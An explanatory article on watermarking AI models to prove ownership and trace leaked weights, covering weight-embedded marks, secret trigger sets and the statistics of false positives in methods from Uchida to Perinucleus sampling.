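# Watermarking AI models to prove ownership and trace leaks

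## What a model watermark is and what it is for

A model watermark is a signal that a developer hides in an AI model so that it can recognise the model later in someone else's hands. The signal can be in the numbers that make up the model or in the answers the model has learned to give to secret inputs. Developers want watermarks because a model costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. A watermark does not prevent copying. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes its use after a theft, when the owner comes across a suspicious model, identifies it as its own and can then claim it. If the developer put a different watermark in each copy it handed out, the watermark in a leaked copy also shows who received that copy. Researchers have worked on such methods since 2017, according to MPAI, a standards body that published a specification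 for testing them in 2026.

### Weights and leaked copies

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights by starting from more or less arbitrary values and adjusting them, example after example, until the outputs are good. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

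A finished large language model is a file, or a set of files, holding billions of weights, and whoever has them can run the model. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, noted in a 2024 report on openly released models that users can run these models on their own or rented machines, where the developer has little chance of monitoring their use. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, an attacker who takes the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Although a leak of the weights gives away the whole model, weights are easier to guard than know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that know-how is spread over code, documents and people's heads, while weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on secured servers.

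Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot take them back. The developer can ask a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face to remove the file, but as NTIA observed, people who have already downloaded it can share it by other routes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise treats the release of weights as irrevocable. Both works discuss deliberate release, but the argument applies equally to a leak, such as that of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Each copy works exactly as well as the original and can itself be copied any number of times.

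The copies are also identical. Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to ten business partners for early testing and the file then appears on a public website, much as happened with a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024 (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). The leaked file will exactly match all ten copies, so the company can tell that the model is its own but not which partner leaked it. If the leaker has also retrained the model a little, the match is no longer exact, and even the claim of ownership needs other evidence.

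### Channel logos and marked film copies

Television channels put a logo in a corner of the picture. Anyone who sees the programme, live or recorded, can tell which channel it came from without special equipment. But every viewer receives the same logo, so the logo on a pirated recording doesn't show who made the recording.

Film studios use marks that the audience cannot see to help trace pirated recordings. Version 1.3 of the specification from Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a joint venture of Hollywood studios, requires cinema playback equipment to insert a hidden code into the picture and sound while the film is running. The code has at least 35 bits. Sixteen give the time, in fifteen-minute steps over a year, and nineteen give the location, which is enough for about 524,000 places or serial numbers. Even a critical viewer must not notice the code, yet it has to survive compression,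 cropping, resizing, added noise and collusion, in which pirates combine several recordings to change or remove the code. Investigators may use up to thirty minutes of a recording to read it. The payload, meaning the message that the mark carries, had the same sixteen and nineteen bits in the 2005 version, according to Bilgin and Marcellin's *JPEG2000 for Digital Cinema*.

Studios also mark the advance copies of films, or screeners, that they send to critics. *Forensic Watermarking for UHD Video* (2015), a set of industry slides, describes encryption as a way to prevent piracy and watermarking as a way to deter it. A company that lends a model to ten partners can likewise put a different hidden mark in each copy.

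A logo on a film works because viewers see it, but a model's weights can't carry a visible mark like this. Nobody looks at weights, and anyone who did would see pages of small decimal fractions, whether or not the model was marked. Reading a model's mark takes a key, which is the secret needed to find it, and a test that compares what the key extracts with what chance would produce. *SEW* (2026), a paper on marks in a model's answers, includes in the basic idea that only the owner, who holds the key, can extract the mark. "Invisible" also has a different meaning for models. A film mark must be invisible to the eye, whereas MPAI measures the imperceptibility of a model mark by how much the model's performance differs before and after marking.

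Another difference, which may matter more in practice, is that a thief can make money from a stolen model while keeping its file on a private server. Customers see only the model's answers, so the owner can search only those for a watermark. By contrast, a pirated film is worth nothing unless people can watch it, and anyone who can watch it can record it and search the recording for a code.

### Whose model, and whose copy

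A suspect model is one that an owner believes someone copied from its own. A watermark can show who owns the suspect model and which recipient's copy it came from.

An owner can recognise its own model by checking whether the mark is present. Researchers call a mark that carries no other information zero-bit. Boenisch notes that an owner who puts the same mark in every copy cannot work out which of the parties with access stole the model. To tell copies apart, the owner needs a multi-bit mark, which carries a payload such as a recipient number. MPAI uses *detection* to mean finding out whether a known mark is present, and *decoding* to mean extracting the payload.

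A payload of *b* bits can take 2^*b* values, so ten bits give 1,024 values, which is enough to number 1,000 recipients but not to justify accusing one of them. A decoder that expects ten bits will read ten bits from any model, and if the model carries no mark, those bits are effectively random. Since 1,000 of the 1,024 values are assigned to recipients, an unrelated model would nearly always seem to point to one of them. With 35 bits, as in the cinema code, and the same 1,000 recipients, random bits would match a recipient's number about once in 34 million readings. The owner therefore needs either spare bits or a separate yes-or-no mark to check first whether the model is watermarked.

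What a developer needs a watermark to show depends on how the model got out. Xu and colleagues describe two situations in which developers want to prove where a model came from. In one, a private model leaks through an employee or a cyberattack, and the developer would like to know both whether the model is theirs and whose copy leaked. In the other, a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence, and somebody makes small changes and redistributes the result against the terms. Because everyone downloaded the same file, a watermark can show only whether the model came from the developer, not which recipient redistributed it.

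Detecting a watermark may satisfy the owner but leave a third party unconvinced because, as Boenisch points out, a mark with no link to the owner's identity is of little use for claiming copyright in court. A payload can identify which copy was leaked, but not who leaked it. The code in a cinema film, for example, can be traced to a location and a quarter of an hour, but not to the person who was holding the camera.

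### White-box and black-box checks

How an owner can read a watermark depends on their access to the suspect model. In a white-box check, the owner examines the model's weights directly. In a black-box check, the owner can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer could.

The two main kinds of mark roughly follow this division. A *weight mark* is a pattern in the values of the weights, and reading it normally requires a white-box check. A *trigger mark* is a behaviour that the developer trains into the model, so that it responds to certain secret inputs with odd answers that no other model would be likely to give. These inputs and answers together are the *trigger set*. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the inputs and counts how often it returns the chosen answers. According to Boenisch, the model is likely to be an illegitimate copy if that share is above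 some threshold close to 100 per cent. The training resembles planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can set off at will, except that the developer does it to its own model.

Boenisch considers the black-box situation more realistic, because a thief who sells access to a model will not show anyone the weights. That is right for a covert commercial thief, but much less so for a leak, where the file is on a public website and the owner can download it. Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, argue that black-box checks also tend to be less robust, since whoever runs the service can tamper with the outputs before the owner sees them. They advocate a white-box method, but their point about tampering is valid.

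### What a usable mark needs

Requirements for a watermark vary from paper to paper but share a common core. The marked model must do its ordinary work as well as it would without the mark. The mark must be robust, meaning the owner can still read it after someone has changed the model, for instance by training it further (fine-tuning), setting its smallest weights to zero (pruning) or storing the weights less precisely (quantization). It needs enough capacity for the payload. It should also be secret, because a thief who can find the mark can try to remove it.

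The remaining requirement is a low false-positive rate: the test should almost never find the mark in a model that never carried it. *BlackMarks* (2019), which presents a multi-bit trigger mark, argued for adding this to the requirements proposed in earlier work. Boenisch illustrates its importance with a test that gives a positive result for every model, which would catch every stolen copy but also implicate every honest developer. Real tests can produce false positives too. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Model Watermarking and Theft Detection*, warns that models trained on similar data can come to behave alike without any copying. Yet MPAI characterises a watermarking method by its imperceptibility, robustness and computational cost, and not by its false-positive rate. The specification does define one comparison with a significance level of 0.05, but a test at that level finds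 a relation about one time in twenty when none exists, which is weak support for an accusation of theft.

The same requirement goes by different names:

| Requirement | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Unchanged performance | fidelity (Boenisch, *BlackMarks*); harmlessness (Xu and colleagues); imperceptibility (MPAI) |
| Robustness | robustness (all four) |
| Capacity | capacity (Boenisch, *BlackMarks*) |
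| Secrecy | secrecy (Boenisch); stealthiness (Xu and colleagues); security (*BlackMarks*) |
| Low false-positive rate | integrity (Boenisch, *BlackMarks*); reliability (Xu and colleagues) |

Boenisch uses "reliability" differently, to mean that the test seldom misses a real copy. The requirements also conflict. A longer payload, or a mark strong enough to survive retraining, generally requires a bigger change to the model, which can reduce the model's performance and the mark's secrecy. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a "trilemma" between persistence (its word for robustness), capacity and fidelity.

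### The word "fingerprint"

The word "fingerprint" has at least three senses in this field. In the cinema specification and many papers on models, it means the code that differs from copy to copy. Boenisch and MPAI use it for a trait that identifies a model although nobody planted it. Xu and colleagues report that this was once the only meaning in work on models, but that recent authors also call trigger marks fingerprints. Xu and colleagues therefore use "fingerprinting" for everything that identifies a model, planted or not.

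From here on, a *recipient mark* is a mark that differs from copy to copy and identifies who received each one. It can be a weight mark or a trigger mark. A *natural fingerprint* is a trait that nobody planted. The word "fingerprint" does not appear on its own.

### Marks on generated content

Watermarks on a model are easy to confuse with watermarks on its output. A text watermark, for example, slightly shifts the probabilities with which a language model picks its next words, so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-written. This helps establish where an essay came from, but it is a poor guide to who holds the weights. In many schemes, the software that runs the model adds the watermark as it picks the words, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with other software can produce text without the watermark.

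The distinction between model watermarks and text watermarks is not always clear. The Alan Turing Institute's guide describes model watermarking as embedding signatures in a model's outputs. Xu and colleagues point to methods that train a text watermark into the weights, so it is copied along with the model file. They still class these as text watermarks because the aim is to trace the text. Classifying by aim makes sense because the aim also determines what counts as a failure. A text watermark has failed if a paraphrase removes it from an essay, while a model watermark has failed if the owner can no longer recognise the model after someone has copied and altered the weights.

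## Writing a mark into the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues presented what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a deep neural network. They trained a network to do its task and carry a message in its weights at the same time. Later methods add the message to a model that is already trained, which is much quicker and makes the false-positive rate easier to calculate.

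### Training a network to carry a message

Uchida and colleagues put the mark in one layer of a small image classifier. The layer had 64 filters, blocks of weights that the network slides across an image to pick out features. Each filter had 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Anyone can reorder the filters without changing the network's output, provided they reorder the next layer to match. Uchida and colleagues therefore averaged the 64 filters position by position, which gave a list *w* of 576 numbers that stays the same whatever the order.

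The key is a secret matrix *X*, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each number in *w*. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in *w* by the number at the same position in row *j* and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. In matrix notation, the owner computes *Xw* and looks at the signs.

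In an unmarked network those signs are arbitrary. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are, so Uchida and colleagues added a second term to the loss that is large when the signs are wrong:

*E*(*w*) = *E*₀(*w*) + *λE*ᵣ(*w*)

*E*ᵣ(*w*) = −Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)], with *y* = sigmoid(*Xw*)

Here *E*₀ is the ordinary loss, *b*ⱼ is the message bit the owner wants to write, and *λ*, which they set to 0.01, controls how much the mark counts. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), maps any number *z* into the range from 0 to 1. When *b*ⱼ is 1, the penalty for row *j* is −log *y*ⱼ. If the sum for that row is +5, then *y*ⱼ is 0.993 and the penalty is only 0.007. If the sum is −5, the penalty is about 5, and the next training steps push *w* towards row *j* of *X*, which stays fixed throughout, until the sum turns positive.

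Uchida and colleagues trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. With a 256-bit mark, its error on the 10,000 test pictures was 7.97 per cent, against 8.04 per cent without one. The difference is seven pictures, so the mark did no measurable harm. They explain this by noting that a neural network has more weights than it needs, so many settings of the weights do the task about equally well. The extra term steers training towards a setting that also carries the message.

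They also tried simpler keys, which tied each bit to a single number in *w* or to the difference between two. These raised the error to 8.21 and 8.37 per cent and distorted the distribution of the weights enough that an outsider could have noticed the mark. The random key spreads every bit over all 576 numbers and leaves the distribution looking normal. The 256 bits can share these numbers without interfering because, as *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains, the rows of a random matrix are nearly at right angles to each other. Pushing *w* along one row hardly changes the sum computed with another.

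The layer's size limits how many bits it can hold. Each bit places one condition on *w*, and training generally cannot meet more conditions than there are numbers to adjust. When Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights, the error rose to 8.93 per cent. The same message did no harm in a layer with 2,304. The 256-bit mark had no wrong bits after fine-tuning. It also survived when they set the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights to zero, and at 80 per cent only two bits were wrong. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a small image classifier and today's language models have billions of weights.

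When the finished classifier was marked without further training, a change strong enough to make all the bits readable raised the error to 10.57 per cent, and a weaker change left about a third of the bits wrong. Continuing the training with the extra loss term worked, and the error was 7.70 per cent, compared with 7.66 per cent after the same extra training without a mark. But an owner who wanted a different mark in each copy would have to repeat that training for every copy.

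### Adding a faint pattern to a finished model

*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) borrows a faster method from mobile phones. In CDMA, many phones transmit on the same frequency at once, and each multiplies its bits by its own long sequence of random plus and minus signs. The base station multiplies the combined signal by one phone's sequence and adds up the result. That phone's signal accumulates, while the others mostly cancel out. A model's owner can do the same with weights in place of radio waves.

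Take a mark of one bit. The owner secretly picks *R* weights and tosses a coin for each to get a sign *s*ᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The positions and signs are the key. To write a 1, the owner adds *γs*ᵢ to each chosen weight, where *γ* is a small amplitude, and to write a 0 the owner subtracts it. To read the bit, the owner computes the correlation

*C* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

In an unmarked model this sum consists of weights with random signs, which largely cancel. If the weights are centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*, then *C* is also centred on zero, and its own standard deviation, or standard error, is *σ*√*R*. In a marked model each weight contributes an extra *s*ᵢ × *γs*ᵢ = *γ*, because a sign multiplied by itself is always +1. These contributions all point the same way and add up to *γR*. The signal grows in proportion to *R* and the noise only to √*R*, so even a very faint pattern stands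 out when enough weights carry it. Dividing one by the other shows how far the mark moves the correlation from zero:

margin = *γR* / (*σ*√*R*) = (*γ*/*σ*)√*R* standard errors

An amplitude of 6*σ*/√*R* therefore gives a margin of six standard errors. With *R* = 10,000, each weight changes by 0.06*σ*. The noise in *C* has a standard deviation of 100*σ*, and the mark adds 600*σ*. If *σ* is 0.02, a weight of 0.0153 becomes either 0.0165 or 0.0141, and nobody without the key could tell that it had changed.

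For a longer message, the owner tosses a new set of signs for every bit and adds all the patterns to the same weights. Because the patterns partly cancel, *T* of them change a typical weight by √*T* times as much as one, which gives a rule of thumb:

change per weight ≈ margin × √(*T*/*R*) × *σ*

This probably explains why Uchida and colleagues had trouble with their finished classifier. Writing 256 bits into 576 numbers with a margin of six would change each number by 4*σ*, which would swamp the original values. In a layer of ten million weights, the same message would change each weight by only 0.03*σ*.

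Pagnotta and colleagues made two additions. The owner keeps a copy of the original weights and subtracts them from the suspect model's weights before computing the correlation, so the original weights no longer act as noise. They also used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that whoever reads the mark can repair some misread ones. They marked four small networks for images, text and sound. The largest loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, and marking a network of about 200,000 weights took 11 seconds.

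Correlation works only if every weight is still in its original position, but a thief can rearrange or rewrite weights without changing the model's behaviour.

### The false-positive rate

The owner must set a threshold above which the correlation counts as a mark. For an unmarked model, *C* closely follows a normal distribution, so the false-positive rate is the area under the bell curve beyond the threshold. The table gives this rate and the chance of missing an unaltered copy whose mark has a margin of six.

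| Threshold in standard errors | Finds the mark in an unmarked model | Misses a marked copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 |

For a single bit, a margin of six is too small if the owner wants both errors to be very rare. A larger margin requires more weights. At the same amplitude of 0.06*σ*, 40,000 weights give a margin of 12, and a threshold of 6 then makes the probability of each error about one in a billion.

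The calculation needs hardly any assumptions about the suspect model, because the randomness comes from the owner's coin tosses. If the owner works out the standard error from the suspect's own weights, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of this kind, guarantees that the chance of exceeding *t* standard errors is at most e^(−*t*²/2), whatever those weights are. For *t* = 6 that is 1 in 66 million. Training on similar data should not make a model's weights match a secret list of coin tosses, so the Alan Turing Institute's warning that models trained this way can come to behave alike is much less of a worry here.

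The calculation requires a key that the owner fixed before seeing the suspect model. Someone who chooses the key's signs afterwards can copy them from the weights and get an enormous correlation in any model. Some schemes derive marks from hashes to prevent this. One of them, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), reports that several weight marks resist fine-tuning and pruning but remain partly open to forging or overwriting.

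Trying many keys also raises the false-positive rate. With a thousand keys and a threshold of six, the chance that at least one matches an unmarked model is about one in a million. The increase is harder to quantify for the method of Sangeeth and colleagues, which adds a sequence generated by a short formula to the weights of one layer and later searches for the formula's settings that best fit the suspect model. The best fit among many candidates will always look better than a typical one, so the false-positive rate for a single test applies only if the owner has kept the key and doesn't need to search.

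If a mark has many bits, another test is to count how many come out right. In an unmarked model, each bit is right half the time. Uchida and colleagues' unmarked classifier had 120 of 256 bits right, close to the 128 expected by chance. The chance that an unmarked model would have at least 254 right, as their marked network did after heavy pruning, is about 3 in 10^73.

The percentage of correct bits means little without the total number of bits. Pagnotta and colleagues required 90 per cent but wrote that anything above 58 per cent could be considered reasonable proof. Random bits would match more than 58 per cent of their shorter mark, which has 152 bits, about one time in fifty. They would practically never do so for the longer mark, a one-kilobyte picture. Pagnotta and colleagues also found no false positives among 50 unmarked image classifiers, but this is much weaker evidence than the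 arithmetic because it is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6 per cent.

### A mark that records when and where a model was stolen

Most of this work used small networks. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) still described marks inside language models as "relatively under explored". According to *LineageMark* (2026), existing methods mainly serve a single owner, who inserts one mark and later checks for it.

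In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who has broken into a data centre and smuggles a language model's weights out over the network. To help investigate such a theft, they mark the weights with a 128-bit payload giving the time and the origin, such as the data centre or server. An investigator who found the stolen file could then tell when and where it was taken. The researchers judged this the most promising of the three defences they examined.

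The method closely follows the faint pattern described above. Brown and colleagues pad the payload with zeros to 447 bits, add 64 check bits from an error-correcting code to make 511, and pad the result with zeros to 640. They choose *R* weights at random in one layer of the model and add a pattern of random signs for each bit, with an amplitude of 6*σ*/√*R*. To read the mark, they correlate the suspect model's weights with each pattern, take the signs of the results and run the error correction. Unlike Pagnotta and colleagues, they do not subtract the original weights.

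One further step is meant to protect the mark from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Brown and colleagues run a batch of 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, through the model, compute the gradient *g* for the chosen weights, and remove from the mark Δ*w* whatever part lies along it:

Δ*w* ← Δ*w* − (*g*·Δ*w* / ‖*g*‖²) *g*

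The mark is then at right angles to *g*, so to a first approximation it does not affect the model's loss on that text, and a training step along *g* does not affect the mark. Removing *g* from the mark barely changes it, since *g* is only one direction out of *R*. The removal may also achieve little, because fine-tuning follows many different gradients and a random pattern is already nearly at right angles to almost all of them. Brown and colleagues report no comparison with a mark that skips this removal.

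A stronger guarantee exists for image networks, but only under a narrow condition. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that fine-tuning leaves certain frequency components of a filter unchanged if the layer's input contains only low frequencies.

Brown and colleagues computed the mark in 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, with the weights and data already loaded. A company could therefore write a new mark every time it loads a model onto a server. They then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong afterwards, and the error correction recovered the whole payload.

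They say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their fine-tuning was also light compared with the theft they describe, in which the attacker drastically compresses the weights and then retrains the model to repair the damage. In their compression experiments, this retraining took up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the fine-tuning in the test of the mark. They do not report whether the mark survives this compression and retraining.

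It is also hard to tell how faint the mark is, because Brown and colleagues do not state *R*, the number of weights that carry it. All 640 patterns go into the same weights, so the typical change is about 25 times larger than for one bit, or 152*σ*/√*R*. With 10,000 weights, the change would be 1.5*σ*, more than the typical size of the weights, and interference between the patterns would cut the margin from 6 to about 3.3. With 2.3 million weights, the change would be only 0.1*σ*. The paper also gives no figure for the marked model's performance.

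### Can the error correction cope with 3 per cent?

Brown and colleagues used a BCH code, a type of code whose check bits let a decoder find and correct a limited number of errors. The table in Han's *BCH Codes* shows that a 511-bit code can correct seven errors with 448 message bits and eight with 439. It has no entry for 447, but the University of Victoria's lecture slides, *Minimal Polynomials and BCH Codes* (2016), describe a variant with one extra check bit that corrects the same number of errors. The code with 447 message bits therefore also corrects seven.

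Seven errors in 511 bits is an error rate of 1.4 per cent, and a rate of 3 per cent means about 15 errors. If errors occurred independently at the 3 per cent rate, the decoder would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time.

The figures can still be reconciled. Of the 447 message bits, 319 are padding, which the reader knows are zeros. A reader who sets them to zero, whatever the weights show, is left with 192 uncertain bits, of which 128 are payload and 64 are check bits. Coding theorists call this shortening the code. The code can correct up to seven errors, which is 3.6 per cent of 192 bits, so the shortened code can barely cope with an error rate of 3 per cent. At that rate there would be 5.8 errors on average, but about 22 per cent of the time there would be eight or more, which is too many to correct. The full recovery that Brown and colleagues report is plausible if they shortened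 the code in this way, or if their actual error rates were well below 3 per cent.

A better code would remove the difficulty. Han's table also lists a 511-bit code with 130 message bits that corrects 55 errors, or nearly 11 per cent of the bits. It would hold the same payload in the same space and tolerate almost eight times as many errors.

The check bits also serve as the spare bits that guard against reading a payload from an unmarked model. The 192 bits read from such a model come within seven errors of a valid codeword only about once in ten million readings, so the decoder would nearly always report a failure instead of a false time and place.

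### Reading a weight mark from generated text

The methods described so far all need a white-box check, which *VertMark* (2026) calls difficult to apply in practice. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) puts a pattern in the weights that can be detected in the text the model writes.

The owner adds a list of small random numbers, *ξ*, to the weights of one layer. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*, and they are the key. The marked model then has slightly different preferences among words. To test a text *y* written in response to a prompt *x*, the owner needs the key, the text and its own unmarked weights *θ*. It computes the gradient of log *p*(*y*|*x*), the logarithm of the probability that the unmarked model would write that text. This gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would make the text more likely. The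 test statistic measures how well the gradient lines up with the key:

*ψ* = ⟨*ξ*, ∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)⟩ / (*τ* ‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. This is the same calculation as the correlation *C*, with the gradient in place of the suspect model's weights.

The method works because, for a small *ξ*, the top of the fraction is approximately log *p*(*y*|*x*) under the marked model minus log *p*(*y*|*x*) under the unmarked one. A large positive value means the marked model was more likely than the unmarked one to write the text. If the text is independent of the key, because a person or an unrelated model wrote it, *ψ* follows the standard normal distribution exactly, so a value above 3 occurs once in 740 texts. This guarantee, like the one for the correlation *C*, comes from the randomness of the key.

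The guarantee covers only false positives. How often the test recognises marked text depends on the model and the text. Block and colleagues tested three language models with up to 8 billion weights, each on 1,000 prompts taken from news articles. Longer answers were easier to recognise. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was the hardest model to mark because its text is more predictable, which leaves fewer close choices for the noise to change. Stronger noise generally helped until the approximation broke down.

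The mark hardly changed the quality of the models. On school mathematics problems, the marked version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1 per cent and the unmarked version 63.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two models scored slightly higher with the mark. When another AI model compared answers from the marked and unmarked versions of Llama, it chose the marked version's 45 per cent of the time, just below the 46 to 54 per cent that Block and colleagues found when they compared the unmarked model with itself.

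An owner who suspects that an online service is running a stolen model can ask it as many questions as the service allows. The owner could add up the gradients for all the answers and compute *ψ* once from the total. For an innocent model, *ψ* would still be exactly normally distributed, while a real mark should become clearer with every answer. If the owner later obtained the model file, they could also correlate *ξ* with the weights directly.

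Block and colleagues, however, wanted to mark the text "instead of the model itself". They therefore tested robustness by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and by translating texts into French and back, but did not fine-tune the marked model. A thief's fine-tuning would move the suspect model away from the weights at which the owner computes the gradient, and it is still unknown how quickly that would weaken the test.

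## Training the model to answer secret triggers

To add a trigger mark, the owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret inputs. Those answers are much easier to recognise than the faint tendency that GaussMark has to detect across many words.

### Pictures with random labels

The method goes back to two papers on image classifiers. Zhang, Molloy and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, tried three kinds of trigger: training pictures with a word added, training pictures with a pattern of noise added, and pictures unrelated to the classifier's task. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract pictures and labeled each with a randomly chosen class, such as "automobile".

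To embed the watermark, Adi and colleagues added two trigger pictures to every batch of 100 ordinary ones during training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, which make 500 batches, so each trigger appeared about ten times in every pass through the data and about 600 times over the 60 passes. The training was otherwise unchanged, and a wrong answer to a trigger raised the loss like any other wrong answer. They also watermarked finished classifiers by continuing their training with the triggers mixed in. With either method, the classifier gave the chosen answer to all 100 triggers.

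The owner stores the pictures and their labels as the key, and later counts how many of the 100 labels a suspect model matches. The table compares results for classifiers watermarked from the start of training with results for unmarked ones.

| Data set | Classes | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Matches, unmarked | Matches, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7 | 100 |
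| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0 | 100 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to show any harm. Like Uchida and colleagues' figures, they come from small networks and are now mainly of historical interest.

A classifier can learn such exceptions because it has more weights than its task needs, the same surplus that let Uchida and colleagues' network carry a message. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) gives this surplus as the reason backdoors are possible. A hundred random choices among ten classes amount to only 332 bits of information, while Adi and colleagues' network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. The abstract pictures also look nothing like photographs of cars or frogs, so training can change the answers to them with little effect on the answers to photographs. Adi and colleagues warn, however, that accuracy drops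 if the trigger set becomes too large.

### How many matches are enough?

An unrelated model will match some of the labels by luck. With ten classes, each trigger has a one-in-ten chance of matching, so the owner should expect about ten matches out of 100. The unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier had seven. The number of matches *X* follows a binomial distribution:

*P*(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(100 − *i*), summed from *i* = *m* to 100

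Here C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 100 triggers match. For *m* = 30 the sum is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 41 million.

| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model reaches them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 500 |
| 25 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 41 million |
| 40 | 1 in 340 trillion |

With a threshold of 30, the owner can still recognise a copy that has lost two-thirds of its triggers. The owner would miss that copy with the threshold close to 100 per cent that Boenisch describes.

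The formula assumes that the matches are independent, meaning that one match does not make another more likely. This holds if the owner drew every label independently, with equal probabilities, and the suspect model has no connection to those labels. The randomness comes from the owner, as with the coin tosses behind a weight mark, so the classifier's answers don't have to be random. A classifier that calls every abstract picture a frog will still match only about ten labels, because only about ten of the labels are "frog". Adi and colleagues instead assume that a classifier gives random answers to pictures outside its task, which is doubtful because it might well put most abstract pictures into the same class.

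The calculation fails if the owner gives all the triggers the same label. If the owner drew that label at random, the classifier that labels everything a frog has a one-in-ten chance of matching all 100 triggers, and otherwise matches none. The owner must also have fixed the triggers and labels before seeing the suspect model, as with the key to a weight mark.

### Scrambled text

Accidental matches can be much rarer with a language model than with a classifier, because a language model can answer in any words instead of choosing from a limited number of classes. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses only ten triggers. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by a one-word instruction in capitals. The answer is always ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these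 ten triggers mixed with 50 ordinary instructions and answers, which were included to keep it from producing nonsense in general. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one A100 GPU.

The mark's effect on the model's performance depended on the training method. In the simplest version, the researchers updated all the weights and trained the model to predict the jumble as well as the answer, which clearly lowered its scores on standard tests. Updating only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, lowered them even more. The researchers removed the damage by making two changes. They counted only the answer in the loss, so the model no longer had to learn random characters, and they placed the jumble in a normal-looking conversation in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message. Four models marked this way did slightly better than before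 on average over 24 tests, perhaps because the training data included ordinary examples. Another version, which adds a small set of weights that the owner keeps private, also did almost no harm, but it requires a white-box check.

Because all ten triggers share one answer, the model may learn to give that answer to similar jumbles instead of learning each trigger separately. In one marked model that the researchers had fine-tuned further, 36 per cent of similar jumbles also produced the hedgehog answer. Ten matches are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence, but even one is persuasive because few models would answer a jumble with that word. None of the 11 unmarked models in the study did. The word also seldom appears by accident. In 2,000 texts from each of four marked models, it appeared once.

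### Thousands of ordinary sentences

A thief who runs the model as a service can spot scrambled text and refuse to answer it. An ordinary English sentence would go unnoticed, but training a model to follow it with a random word damages the model more. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that a model's performance fell sharply once they planted more than 256 such pairs. They attribute this to the answers being so improbable that training has to distort the model to produce them.

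Their own method, Perinucleus sampling, uses answers that are unusual but sensible. A language model first writes the opening of a sentence, which serves as the trigger. The owner then ranks every next token by the probability that the unmarked model gives it, and excludes the most likely tokens, which together make up 80 per cent of the probability. The owner picks the answer at random from the next three tokens. In one example, the trigger is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" and the answer begins with "as", where most writers would put "in". On average, the unmarked model gives the chosen token a probability of 1.4 per cent.

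Nasery and colleagues fine-tune the model on these pairs with two precautions. After every training step they move the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values, and a quarter of the training data is text that the original model wrote. With 1,024 triggers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they measured these average scores on six standard tests:

| Type of answer | Without the precautions | With the precautions |
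|---|---|---|
| Random token | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus | 58.0 | 61.1 |

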